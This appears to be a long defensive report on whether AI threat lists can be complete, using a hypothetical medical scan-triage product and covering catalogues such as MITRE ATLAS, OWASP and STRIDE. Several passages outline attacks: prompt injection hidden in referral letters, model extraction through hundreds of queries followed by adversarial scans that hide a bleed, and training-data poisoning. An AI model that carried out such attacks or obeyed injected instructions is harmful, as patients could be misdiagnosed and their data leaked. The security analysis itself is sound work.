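Experts disagree about how many unknown attacks remain. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, quotes the security writer Dan Geer, who thinks vulnerabilities are scarce enough for someone to corner the market in them, and Bruce Schneier, who thinks they are plentiful but unevenly spread. Spring argues that there is always another vulnerability, using Rice's theorem, which states that no single procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of what programs do. Spring also argues directly that a function that could label every state of any program as secure or vulnerable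 would first have to establish how many states the program passes through. It would then reveal whether the program ever stops, and Turing proved that no general method can do that.

The theorem has less force for the scan-triage product, because it rules out a method that works on all programs but not a proof about one program. An image classifier is an unusually simple case, because it takes an image of fixed size, does a fixed number of calculations and stops. Spring has two replies to the objection that real computers are finite. One is that a network connection lets a program read and write without limit, which is true of the cloud service but not of a single run of the classifier.

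The other reply, that a finite number of cases can still be too large to check, does apply to the classifier. A greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256^65,536 possible versions, a number with about 158,000 digits, so nobody can test them all. Reading the code doesn't help much either, because what the classifier has learned is stored in its numerical parameters. The code looks the same whether it has learned to detect bleeding or to ignore any scan with a small mark in the corner. Developers can sometimes prove narrower claims, such as that no change below a certain size will alter the score of one particular scan. Such a proof rules out one kind of evasion for that scan, but it doesn't cover larger changes or poisoned training data.

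Attackers also adapt to controls. The example entry on referral letters included a filter that removes text a human reader couldn't see. Once the filter is in place, an attacker has more reason to write the instruction in visible text that reads like ordinary clinical advice. Adding a control can therefore change which threats a complete file would list. But Herley points out that adapting usually takes attackers money or effort, and that realistic assumptions about their costs and knowledge make probabilistic predictions useful. A team can often plan for an attacker's next move or two, so adaptation is mostly a reason to reopen the file after adding a control.

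Combinations of threats are hard to check mainly because there are so many. A file with 24 threats has 276 possible pairs and 2,024 possible groups of three. Most are pointless, since an attacker with a stolen administrator password doesn't also need subtle image noise. The dangerous pairs are those in which one attack disables the control against another, like the altered scan that defeats the check on the drafted report. A team can look for these by writing down what each control depends on, but it will miss combinations that involve threats it hasn't identified.

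Attack records are too sparse to show what a threat list is missing. Suppose 200 hospitals use the scan-triage product for three years, or 600 hospital-years, and nobody reports an attack. If attacks happened independently at a steady rate of one per 200 hospital-years, or one a year across all the customers, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. By the usual statistical standard, the clean record is compatible with that rate. The rate could be higher still if hospitals mistake attacks for ordinary classifier errors, as they probably would. Herley estimates that detecting the benefit of a countermeasure against an attack that hits one user in a million each year would probably take millions of users and several years.

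### Estimating the total from the overlap between two teams

Even if nobody can prove that a list of threats is complete, it might be possible to estimate how many are missing. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them, and counting how many in a second catch carry marks. If many do, the population is probably small. This method is called *capture-recapture*. In software, people search for defects separately, and a defect that a second person also finds counts as recaptured.

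Suppose the product has N real threats. Team A finds n1 of them and team B finds n2, and m threats appear on both lists. If the teams work independently and every threat is equally easy to find, team A should have found about the same share of team B's threats as of all threats:

m / n2 = n1 / N, and therefore N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose team A finds 18 threats in the scan-triage product and team B finds 15, with 9 in common, so together they know of 24. Team A found 9 of team B's 15, or 60%, so its 18 threats are presumably about 60% of the total. That gives an estimated total of N = 18 × 15 / 9 = 30, with 6 still missing. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) describes the method with frogs in a pond and recommends a slightly different formula, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, which gives 29.4 here.

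When the numbers are this small, one decision about whether two threats match can change the estimate substantially. Team A might have written "tampering with the retraining pool" where team B wrote "a hospital returns scans with false reports". If the person comparing the lists treats these as two threats instead of one, the overlap falls to 8 and the number missing rises from 6 to about 9. Spring raises a similar objection about fuzzing, the practice of running a program on many generated, often malformed inputs. It often isn't clear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and the results of two runs aren't statistically independent.

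The product also has to stay the same while the teams count threats. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) applies the overlap estimate to a static codebase, and warns that fixing vulnerabilities may help little if developers add new ones faster than they are fixed. The scan-triage product gets a new classifier every three months, so an estimate made in January may be out of date by May.

Software engineers have tried versions of this since 1972, when Harlan Mills proposed planting artificial defects in a program and counting how many the testers found. But planted defects tended to be easier to find than real ones. In the early 1990s, Eick and colleagues applied capture-recapture to design inspections without planting anything. The inspectors searched separately before each meeting, and the overlap between their lists was used to estimate the total number of defects. Nobody knew the true number,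 so Eick and colleagues asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said yes. This is weak evidence, because inspectors who have all overlooked the same thing will find a low estimate plausible.

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) ran a better test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, using data from software professionals at NASA who had inspected eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight people had read each document, so the researchers could form every possible group of two to six inspectors and compare its estimate with the known number of defects. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method met the researchers' standard of a typical error within 20% and no extreme outliers. With three inspectors, their preferred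 method's estimates were typically 27% too low.

That method, the jackknife estimator, allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues found in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that most evaluations recommended it too, but that the field still lacked experience of applying it.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had inspectors read a text with spelling and grammar mistakes. They too found that the basic method underestimates the number of defects, and they tried sorting the defects into groups first. According to Briand and colleagues, one way of grouping still gave estimates that were too low, and another gave estimates that were too high.

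Using two teams is at the weak end of what Briand and colleagues tested, although a team probably finds more than a single inspector does. Requirements documents are also an easier case, because an inspector can find a contradiction by reading carefully but may never think of membership inference without having heard of it.

### When both teams know the same catalogue

Suppose the scan-triage product has 40 threats, and 20 of them are in a catalogue that both teams have studied. Each team finds each catalogued threat with probability 0.8 and each of the other 20 with probability 0.1. On average, each team finds 16 catalogued threats and 2 others, 18 in all. The expected overlap is 20 × 0.8² + 20 × 0.1² = 13.

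Together, the teams know of about 23 threats. The formula gives an estimated total of 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25, so they conclude that 2 are missing. In fact, 17 are missing, and about 16 of those are outside the catalogue.

This isn't a quirk of the numbers. If both teams have the same chance p of finding a given threat, and p varies from threat to threat, the formula gives approximately

N × (average of p)² / (average of p²)

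The estimate is too low unless every threat is equally easy to find, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. In the example, the estimate is 0.45² / 0.325, or 62% of the real total.

More training on the catalogue makes the estimate more misleading. Suppose each team finds each catalogued threat with probability 0.95, and nothing else changes. On average, each team then finds 21 threats, with about 18 found by both. The estimated number missing drops below 1, while the real number drops only from 17 to 16.

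Estimating the threats outside the catalogue separately is the obvious fix, but it usually fails in practice. The formula gives the correct figure of 20 when applied to the average counts (2 × 2 / 0.2), but in any actual exercise there is about an 82% chance that the two teams have no uncatalogued threat in common, and the formula then divides by zero.

The manufacturer could also choose teams that think differently. Suppose the second team is made up of radiologists and hospital network engineers who have never seen the catalogue. Suppose also that they find each uncatalogued threat with probability 0.8 and each catalogued one with probability 0.1. The two teams now find about 33 of the 40 threats, ten more than before. But their lists share only about 3 threats, so the estimated total rises to around 100. A manufacturer should still prefer teams that think differently, because finding threats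 matters more than estimating their number.

Running more sessions doesn't solve this problem. *Predicting discovery rates of genomic features* (2014), a genetics paper that compares undiscovered gene variants to rabbits that are hard to trap, explains that when the chance of capture varies from animal to animal, no amount of data can rule out a large number of animals that are almost never caught. If the example had 500 more threats, and each team had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding any given one, each team's list would grow by half a threat on average, which nobody would notice.

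A hospital study found that its teams had all overlooked a much more ordinary failure, the omitted dose. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, asked two teams in England to analyse what could go wrong when patients receive the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 9 were of types that the teams hadn't identified, and 7 of those 9 were omitted doses. Comparing the teams' lists could not have revealed this gap, because omitted doses were on neither. Staff don't report every incident, so 7 in 22 isn't the true frequency of omitted doses.

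Low overlap between two teams' lists is still a useful warning. If teams with similar training list few of the same threats, the file is almost certainly unfinished. Close agreement doesn't show that the file is complete, because the teams may just have read the same things.

### Stopping when new threats become rare

Many teams would use a simpler rule, which is to keep holding sessions until they produce few new threats. Here is the average result if teams with the same training as before (0.8 for the 20 catalogued threats, 0.1 for the 20 others) keep analysing the 40-threat product:

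| Session | New threats found | Total found | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 26.8 | 13.2 |

A manufacturer that stops once a session yields fewer than two new threats would stop after the fourth session, with 13 threats still missing. The yield falls quickly because the teams are running out of catalogued threats.

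Geer describes a more formal version called removal-capture, in which the hunter keeps the first catch and measures how much smaller the second is. If each session finds the same share of what remains, the total is n1² / (n1 − n2), where n2 now counts only the new finds. With n1 = 18 and n2 = 5, the total is 324 / 13, or about 25. This equals the earlier estimate from the two lists because both methods make the same assumption.

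The number of new uncatalogued threats per session falls only from 2.0 to 1.8, 1.6 and 1.5, which suggests that many remain. But real sessions produce whole numbers, and a run such as 2, 1, 2, 2 is too short to support any estimate.

Other stopping rules have their own problems. Briand and colleagues discuss comparing the number of defects found with a historical average, which works only if documents have roughly the same density of defects. An unusually short list could mean a good product or a poor search. A minimum number of finds might tempt inspectors to stop once they reach it. Briand and colleagues also mention a study in which inspectors' own guesses about how much they had found had a median error of zero, which was better than most of the formulas. Relying on such guesses for AI attacks would be risky, because an analyst who has never heard of an attack has no reason to allow for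 it in an estimate.

A manufacturer has to stop looking for threats at some point, and a budget or a deadline is a legitimate reason. It should record that reason rather than present a decline in new findings as evidence that few threats remain.

### Is completeness the main difficulty?

Some objections to worrying about completeness are strong enough to change what a manufacturer should do.

Only significant risks matter. The scan-triage product may have hundreds of possible threats, but they lead to a short list of hazards, such as a bleed ranked too low, a wrong finding in a draft, a leak of patient data, or a service that stops working. A clinician and an engineer could probably write most of that list in an afternoon. If each hazard has a good control late in the chain of events, a missing threat matters less. Spring similarly argues that the supply of vulnerabilities in software generally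 is effectively unlimited, and therefore recommends fast patching and resilient systems.

This seems right, and it is a better use of money than a tenth brainstorming session. But the team still needs to know something about the attacks to judge whether a late control will work against them. A rule that a radiologist looks at every scan within the hour works only if every scan appears on the radiologist's list, and an attacker might remove one. The team also can't assume that whatever it missed was minor, as the omitted antibiotic doses show.

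Another objection is that long files dilute attention. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that it was safe, which its original manufacturers took four years to write. The inquiry that followed found that military safety cases in general were too long and gave minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

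Herley argues that security lists in particular keep growing because a new attack can justify adding a measure, but no observation can show that a measure is unnecessary, so measures are never removed. Users given a long, unordered list of advice mostly stop paying attention to it.

The Nimrod safety case missed obvious risks despite all its paperwork, which is also a reason not to assume that shortening a file will fix it. The engineers and aircrew at the aircraft's home base had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave recommended a single concise "risk case" for each type of aircraft, backed by a single risk register. A device maker can similarly put the serious hazards in a short document at the front and keep minor and rejected threats in a register, with a line of explanation for each. Reviewers can then search for omissions without making everyone else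 read 300 entries.

The best-supported objection is that identifying risks is easier than estimating their likelihood or getting controls to work. In the Nimrod safety case, 40% of the risks had not been closed off or properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Listing more risks would not have fixed this. Shebl and colleagues found little relationship between how often their teams expected failures and how often staff reported them. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year.

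A reviewer can at least see a wrong likelihood or an unfinished control, unlike a missing threat. But testing a control also involves searching for attacks, since testers can try only the attacks they think of. Spending on controls therefore doesn't avoid the completeness problem, although it narrows the search to attacks on one control at a time. If the file already contains a serious risk with no working control, the manufacturer should fix that before paying for another search, since an attacker can already exploit it.

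## Threat catalogues and the gaps found between them

A manufacturer that pays for another search can start most cheaply with a threat catalogue that somebody else has compiled. The best known for AI is MITRE ATLAS, a free database run by the research organisation MITRE. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders, its *tactics* are goals an attacker may have, such as getting access to a model, its *techniques* are ways of reaching those goals, and its case studies show how people have attacked particular systems. The May 2026 release has 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 57 case studies.

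A team can use a catalogue to find attacks it hadn't thought of, but it still has to determine whether those attacks would work on the product and whether they would hurt anyone.

### From a catalogue entry to a risk in the file

The team first chooses its catalogues and notes the version of each. Then, for each entry and each part of the product, it asks whether an attacker could do this there. With 101 ATLAS techniques and the four parts of the scan-triage product, that makes 404 questions. At five minutes each, they would take about 34 hours, which is manageable even for a small company, and many of the answers will be obvious.

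If the answer is yes, the team writes a scenario for its own product that states who the attacker is, how they get in, what the software does as a result, and how a patient is harmed. If the answer is no, the team records why.

Some reasons for excluding a threat stay true longer than others. Anyone with the system diagram can check a fact about the design, such as "The classifier takes no text". "Nobody outside the company could get the parameters" is a guess about other people, and it can become false without any change to the product. It helps to write next to each reason what would make it untrue. For example, the scan-triage manufacturer could exclude a whole list of attacks on AI agents because its language model can't use tools, send messages or run code. If next year's release lets the model search the image archive by itself, the team has to go through that list again.

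One ATLAS technique is extracting a model through its inference interface, the connection through which other software sends the model inputs and receives its outputs. An analyst at the scan-triage manufacturer might well mark it as not applicable, because the classifier isn't open to the public and a typical hospital might send it only 40 head scans a day. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) illustrates extraction with a synthetic curve on which a copy of a text model reaches 92% of the original's accuracy after a million queries. At 40 scans a day, that many queries would take about 68 years.

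A colleague checks the exclusion and finds two problems. First, the software accepts images without checking that they came from the scanner, so an intruder on the hospital network can send old scans from the archive and isn't limited to new patients. Second, the classifier started as a pretrained model that other companies can buy. An attacker who buys it only has to learn what the further training changed, which probably takes far fewer queries.

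The team reverses the decision and writes a scenario. An intruder with a stolen hospital login sends the classifier 700 old scans a night for a month and records the urgency scores. The intruder trains a copy of the classifier on these scores, uses the copy to find small changes that make a bleed look routine, and applies them to a new patient's scan. The file already lists the resulting hazard, a bleed ranked too low. The new controls are a check on where each image came from, a nightly limit on scans, and an alarm when an old scan arrives again. The old scans would also clutter the radiologist's list, so the hospital might notice the attack if someone has explained what the clutter could mean.

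CyberDefenders' guide describes a precedent for this. In 2020, Microsoft's red team (employees who attack the company's own systems to test them) queried an internal model until they could build a copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used those inputs to make the real model approve cloud resources it should have refused.

The scenario combines several ATLAS techniques, including using a valid account, extracting the model and crafting adversarial data. An ATLAS technique is usually one step in an attack, and some steps, such as reading the manufacturer's published research, harm nobody by themselves. A risk file with one row per technique would be long and still wouldn't show how anyone gets hurt.

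Finally, the team looks for threats in its file that match no catalogue entry. It should keep these, because it would have missed them if it had relied on the catalogue alone.

### What the main catalogues contain

Several other organisations publish lists that a manufacturer might use alongside ATLAS. The US taxonomy is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), by Vassilev and colleagues. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes separate top-ten lists for machine learning, language models and agents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published an AI threat landscape and, later, guidance on good practice.

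| Catalogue | What one entry is | Version and size | Main blind spots for the scan-triage product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | A step in an attack | May 2026: 101 techniques | Failures without an attacker; effects on patients |
| NIST AI 100-2 | A class of attack, by type of AI and attacker's aim | 2025 edition: no fixed count | Conventional security; attacks that pass from one model to another |
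| OWASP, machine learning | A broad security risk | 2023 draft: 10 | Prompt injection |
| OWASP, language models | A broad security risk | 2025 edition: 10 | The image classifier |
| OWASP, agents | A risk of AI that acts through tools | December 2025: 10 | Most of the product, which only ranks and drafts |
| ENISA threat landscape | A deliberate or accidental threat to data, models, people or processes | December 2020: no fixed count | Most attacks on language models |

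The sizes of the catalogues aren't comparable because their units differ. OWASP's single entry on prompt injection covers several kinds of attack that a more detailed list could separate. Counts differ even for the same ATLAS release. MITRE (2026) lists 101 techniques in its data file, while EC-Council, a company that certifies security professionals, gives 170 because it includes sub-techniques.

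A top-ten list also omits any risk its editors rank below tenth. The NIST taxonomy covers predictive models, such as the classifier, separately from generative ones, such as the language model, so a team that assigns each half to a different analyst could miss attacks that affect both. For example, an altered scan that lowers the urgency score can also lead the language model to draft a reassuring report.

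ATLAS is growing quickly. MITRE (2021) launched it with 30 techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 for September 2025, and by the following May there were 101. Anyone whose risk file was complete against ATLAS in September would have had at least 35 more techniques to consider by May. Not all of these would matter to the scan-triage product, because many concern agents. But *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the database every month, so a claim to be "complete against ATLAS" means little without a date.

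Who contributes to ATLAS probably affects what it includes. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their help with the latest phase of work. Five are banks, several sell security products or services, and only one, HCA Healthcare, runs hospitals. An unusual attack on a bank's chatbot therefore seems more likely to enter ATLAS quickly than one on a head scanner.

Every ATLAS technique is based on published research or a documented incident. This keeps out speculation, but it also excludes attacks known only to the attackers who use them. MITRE labels each technique by maturity: *feasible* if it has worked in research, *demonstrated* if it has worked in a realistic test, and *realized* if someone has used it in a real attack. For a team short of time, these labels are better for deciding which entries to examine first than for hiding the feasible ones. Hiding those would remove the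 published laboratory attacks that a manufacturer has most trouble calling unforeseeable.

ISO/IEC 27090 is international guidance on security threats to AI systems. It covers AI in general, so a device maker still has to work out how each threat could harm a patient.

Guidance for medical devices makes that connection easier. ISO/TS 24971-2 applies ISO 14971 to machine learning, and its annexes start from safety hazards and the events that lead to harm. AAMI's CR515:2025 is a consensus report on the security of AI in devices. FDA recognises it, so a manufacturer can cite it in a US application.

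FDA's January 2025 draft guidance gives seven examples of AI threats: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. Overfitting, bias and drift are usually quality problems, but FDA includes them because an attacker can cause or exploit them. The list doesn't include prompt injection, so if the scan-triage manufacturer used only these examples, it would do a reasonable job on the classifier but might overlook the most obvious attack on the report drafts.

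### A threat list that manufacturers must consider

Carmakers have less choice because UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires them to consider every threat in Part A of Annex 5, "as well as any other relevant risk". The regulation applies in the EU, Japan and other countries. The annex groups threats under headings such as back-end servers, communication channels, software updates, unintended human actions and external connections, and matches them with mitigations. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient for a vehicle, the manufacturer must use another appropriate one.

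The draft European standard on AI security does the opposite: its list of assets is mandatory for compliance, and its threats are only examples.

An approval authority can go through a binding threat list line by line, and no manufacturer can claim that it had never heard of a listed attack. The list also helps engineers who want money to analyse an unlikely threat, because they can point to the regulation instead of persuading a manager that the threat is serious.

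The main disadvantage is that a legal list changes slowly. Countries have to agree on amendments to a UN regulation, while MITRE can add a technique next month. No heading in Annex 5 is devoted to machine learning. The incidents that Foundjem and colleagues collected include a test in which three small stickers on the road could make a Tesla's Autopilot steer into the wrong lane. A carmaker would have to stretch an entry about false data to cover this, or treat it as an "other relevant risk". Either way, the carmaker has to think of the attack first, as a device maker does.

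The regulation also calls for an "exhaustive" risk assessment. No authority can verify that an assessment is exhaustive, for the same reasons nobody can verify that a medical risk file is actually complete. But an assessor can check the annex, so a company under time pressure will probably put most of its effort there.

For medical devices, a short binding list of broad attack classes that leaves manufacturers free to choose among the detailed catalogues seems better than a long legal annex. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act comes close to this because it names only broad classes.

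### Looking for attacks that the catalogues lack

Foundjem and colleagues tested ATLAS by looking for attacks that it didn't contain. The version they used had 52 techniques and 26 case studies. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and kept 12 of the 254 attacks they found. They added attacks from 14 well-known research papers, which brought the total to 26 attack scenarios, and concluded that ATLAS was missing all of them.

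The gap is smaller than it looks from the number of case studies, which the 26 scenarios would double. Foundjem and colleagues describe the scenarios step by step using ATLAS's own techniques, such as crafting adversarial data, evading a model and direct prompt injection. ATLAS lacked these scenarios but already had the methods, so a team that had worked through every technique would have had at least some reason to consider each scenario. The researchers suggest using the 26 to extend the case studies.

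Some of the scenarios also don't belong in a catalogue of attacks on AI. The 12 incidents include a bank fraud with a cloned voice, a Russian disinformation network, a drone that may have attacked Libyan fighters without a human operator, and the theft of $50 million from a cryptocurrency fund. Nobody attacked an AI model in any of these four. One of the 14 papers proposes a defence, a kind of neural network that is harder to fool.

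Beyond those 14 papers, Foundjem and colleagues had a language model extract attack techniques, vulnerabilities and lifecycle stages from 300 articles sampled at random from 4,820. They report threats that ATLAS doesn't cover, including the theft of models through commercial interfaces, but elsewhere in the paper they assign model extraction to an ATLAS technique. So the study is good evidence that ATLAS had too few examples in 2024, but weak evidence that it lacked whole kinds of attack.

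Their search of software projects is more useful to the scan-triage manufacturer. They examined 834 machine-learning projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and 11 from a Python vulnerability database. Of these projects, 86 had at least one reported vulnerability. The most common type was denial of service, which makes a system crash or stop responding. Many flaws came from ordinary components. Flaws in Pillow, an image-handling library, affected 11 projects, and flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts network traffic, affected 10.

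ATLAS isn't meant to list such flaws, because general vulnerability databases already cover them. But the scan-triage classifier almost certainly relies on some image library, and a malformed scan that crashes it could stop all urgency flags in a hospital.

### A taxonomy with a place for every incident

In contrast, the taxonomy in Huwyler (2025), *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, covered all 133 incidents that Huwyler tried to classify with it, which were reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Huwyler reviewed 47 sources and sorted AI threats into nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain and theft of intellectual property. These contain 53 sub-threats, although the method section gives 52.

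The result is better evidence that the domains are broad than that the catalogue is complete. Any incident would fit a scheme with two categories, "deliberate" and "accidental". The domains "misuse" and "unreliable outputs", which accounted for 117 of the 133 incidents, are nearly as broad. A harder test would have been whether each incident matched one of the 53 sub-threats closely enough to suggest a control.

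Huwyler also used the AI Incident Database both to help rank sub-threats by how common they were and to test the taxonomy, so a good fit is less surprising. After supply-chain incidents were counted, only nine remained for the other six domains, which include poisoning and adversarial attacks. This doesn't show that such attacks are rare, because the database includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported.

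The taxonomy makes a good second list, but a manufacturer shouldn't treat it as the definitive "Audit Checklist" for completeness that Huwyler describes. Huwyler points out that ATLAS largely excludes failures without an attacker, OWASP's language-model list doesn't cover other kinds of machine learning, and ENISA's landscape is more descriptive than operational. The new taxonomy includes changes in upstream data, invented facts and incorrect summaries, which an analyst who thinks only about attackers might leave out. Any of these could harm a patient whose scan passes through the scan-triage product.

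Its entries also overlap. A tampered pretrained classifier could count as "Model Backdooring" or "Tainted Open-Source Models" under poisoning, or as "Compromised Pre-trained Model" under supply chain. Listing this one threat in three rows would make the risk file look more thorough without improving protection.

### What a count of 55 threats means

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about this problem in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions to find out which losses insurers publicly say they cover. They therefore needed a detailed list of threats, each traceable to the catalogues that insurers use.

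They acknowledge that many entries overlap. Direct and indirect prompt injection almost always occur together from an insurer's point of view, and AI worms, which spread from one system to another, are mostly a way of delivering indirect prompt injection. They therefore write that the figure of 55 partly reflects "taxonomic granularity", or how finely they divided the subject.

The distribution of entries is a bigger problem for a device maker. Twenty of the 55 entries correspond one to one with two OWASP top-ten lists, one for agents and one for the add-on skills that agents use. Leung and colleagues warn that the skills list is still an early project and the least stable part of their catalogue. Only six entries cover classical machine learning, and one of those is drift. The maker of an image classifier might find more relevant risks in OWASP's ten entries for machine learning than in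 these 55.

Some of their entries describe a combination of features that makes several attacks possible, which most lists don't cover well. One is the "lethal trifecta", a system that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The scan-triage language model reads private data in earlier reports and untrusted content in referral letters, but its drafts go only to the hospital's network. If the manufacturer added a feature that emailed reports to outside clinics, an instruction hidden in a letter could leak patient data as well as falsify a draft. A team that reviewed the email feature and the letters separately could easily miss this.

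Another entry covers dependence on the same underlying model. Insurers worry that one upstream failure could cause claims from many customers at once. Similarly, a hospital that keeps a second company's triage software as a backup might find that both products started from the same pretrained model and make the same mistake on a tampered scan.

### Databases of known AI weaknesses

For ordinary software, a manufacturer can look up each component in public databases of known vulnerabilities. AI models have no widely accepted equivalent. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the available sources and found large differences in quality.

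The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) contained 40 vulnerabilities, all numbered 2022 or 2023, and 10 reports of concrete problems, two of them from 2025. If the scan-triage manufacturer searched it for the pretrained model and found no entry, the manufacturer would learn almost nothing about whether the model was safe, because a database with 40 vulnerabilities for the whole field will omit most models, safe or not.

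The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 1,366 incidents in March 2026. Most reports contain the basic facts, such as the date, the system and who was harmed. Contributors are less consistent about filling in the optional fields for sector, type of failure and attacker's intention, so a search for deliberate attacks in healthcare will miss any incident without those labels. An analyst needs to read the descriptions too.

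Krawczyk and colleagues consider ATLAS and the AI Incident Database the most mature sources they examined, but describe existing efforts to classify AI weaknesses as "incomplete or inconsistent". They describe the sources and judge their quality but don't test them against a common set of known attacks, so readers can't tell from the survey what share of attacks each source misses.

### Why agreement between catalogues proves little

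A manufacturer might compare several catalogues, find the same attacks in all of them, and conclude that the field has settled on a full list. Here is how four lists deal with seven events that could affect the scan-triage product:

| Event | ATLAS | OWASP lists for machine learning and language models | Huwyler | FDA's seven examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a hidden mark enter the retraining pool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
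| An intruder alters a scan so that a bleed looks routine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder copies the classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A referral letter contains a hidden instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An intruder uses a stolen administrator password | Yes | No | No | No |
| A scanner update makes images darker | No | No | Yes | Only if deliberate |
| One altered scan fools the classifier and disables the check on the draft | No | No | No | No |

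The lists agree on the most famous attacks, as one would expect if their editors read the same papers. Several also draw on each other's work. Leung and colleagues built their catalogue from OWASP and MITRE material, and Huwyler used OWASP's assessments of how often threats occur. ATLAS started with 14 of its 16 tactics taken from ATT&CK, MITRE's older database of attacks on ordinary computer systems. OWASP's AI Exchange, an online guide to AI security, has contributed text to both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft European security standard.

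Borrowing between threat catalogues is useful because shared terms let a hospital, a manufacturer and a regulator talk about the same attack. But a list that borrows from another can also omit the same threats, and a second list that repeats an entry adds little evidence about what is missing from both.

The capture-recapture formula fails when one catalogue copies from another, as it did for two teams trained on the same catalogue. Suppose one catalogue has 50 threats, and a second has 45 copied from the first and 5 new ones. The formula would give an estimate of about one threat missing from both, whether the real total was 60 or 600.

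Differences between catalogues are more useful. A manufacturer could combine lists with different starting points, for example ATLAS for attackers' methods, ISO/TS 24971-2 for clinical hazards and a general vulnerability database for software components. It could then begin with the entries that appear on only one list, which its team is least likely to know already. This would probably have caught the stolen password and the scanner update, but not the last event in the table, because that depends on a check, found only in this product, between the classifier and the draft report.

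## Finding threats by analysing the product itself

None of the catalogues listed the attack in which one altered scan fools the classifier and disables the check on the draft report. A team has to study the product itself to find attacks like this. The team can start from the product's parts and their connections, an attacker's goal, the decisions that people and software make, or a grid of everything worth attacking.

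### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

The FDA-funded *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), by MITRE and the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), organises the work around four questions: what the team is building, how it could fail, how to respond, and whether the analysis was good enough. Teams often answer the first question with a data-flow diagram, which shows running programs, stored data, the flows between them, and people or systems outside the manufacturer's control. Dashed outlines, known as *trust boundaries*, separate parts with different levels of trust. A login or a firewall is usually a good place to draw one.

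The scan-triage diagram might have four external entities (the scanner, the referring clinic, the radiologist and the supplier of the pretrained model), four programs (the classifier, the language model, the check on drafts and the cloud retraining service), two data stores (the hospital archive and the retraining pool) and 14 data flows. The team then uses STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat, to ask what could go wrong with each of these. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created STRIDE in 1999, according to Adam Shostack's web page *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*.

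| Kind of threat | Question | Example in the scan-triage product |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could someone pose as this part or person? | An intruder's computer poses as the scanner |
| Tampering | Could someone alter it? | Someone adds false "no bleeding" reports to the retraining pool |
| Repudiation | Could someone deny having done something? | A hospital denies sending a batch of training scans |
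| Information disclosure | Could someone learn something they shouldn't? | Repeated queries reveal whose scans trained the classifier |
| Denial of service | Could someone stop it working? | A malformed scan crashes the image library |
| Elevation of privilege | Could someone gain powers they shouldn't have? | Text in a referral letter gets obeyed like the manufacturer's own instructions |

Some questions apply only to certain types of part. MITRE and MDIC suggest asking all six about programs, up to four about data stores, three about data flows and two about outside parties. The scan-triage diagram would then need 24 + 8 + 42 + 8 = 82 questions, or about 14 hours at ten minutes each.

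The expected answers also help the team see where it hasn't looked hard enough. In the playbook's main example, a fictional ankle monitor that predicts strokes, the first round of brainstorming produced no repudiation or disclosure threats for the monitor itself. MITRE and MDIC take this as a sign that more work is probably needed. They also advise teams to consider what would happen without the existing controls, since a control can fail.

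Repudiation is easy to skip, and the other methods rarely cover it. If there is no record of who sent each scan in the retraining pool, a manufacturer that discovers a poisoned batch can't tell which scans to remove and may have to throw away the whole pool.

STRIDE depends on the diagram being right. If a contractor's remote-support tool isn't on it, the team asks no questions about that tool. The diagram shows connections but not the order of events, so MITRE and MDIC recommend adding diagrams of important sequences and of the product's modes of operation.

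Another risk is that the team draws one trust boundary around the whole hospital and treats everything inside as safe. MITRE and MDIC warn that a manufacturer can silently transfer risk to its customers this way, for instance by merely telling them to install the device on a secure network. The hospital then becomes responsible for threats that nobody has described to it.

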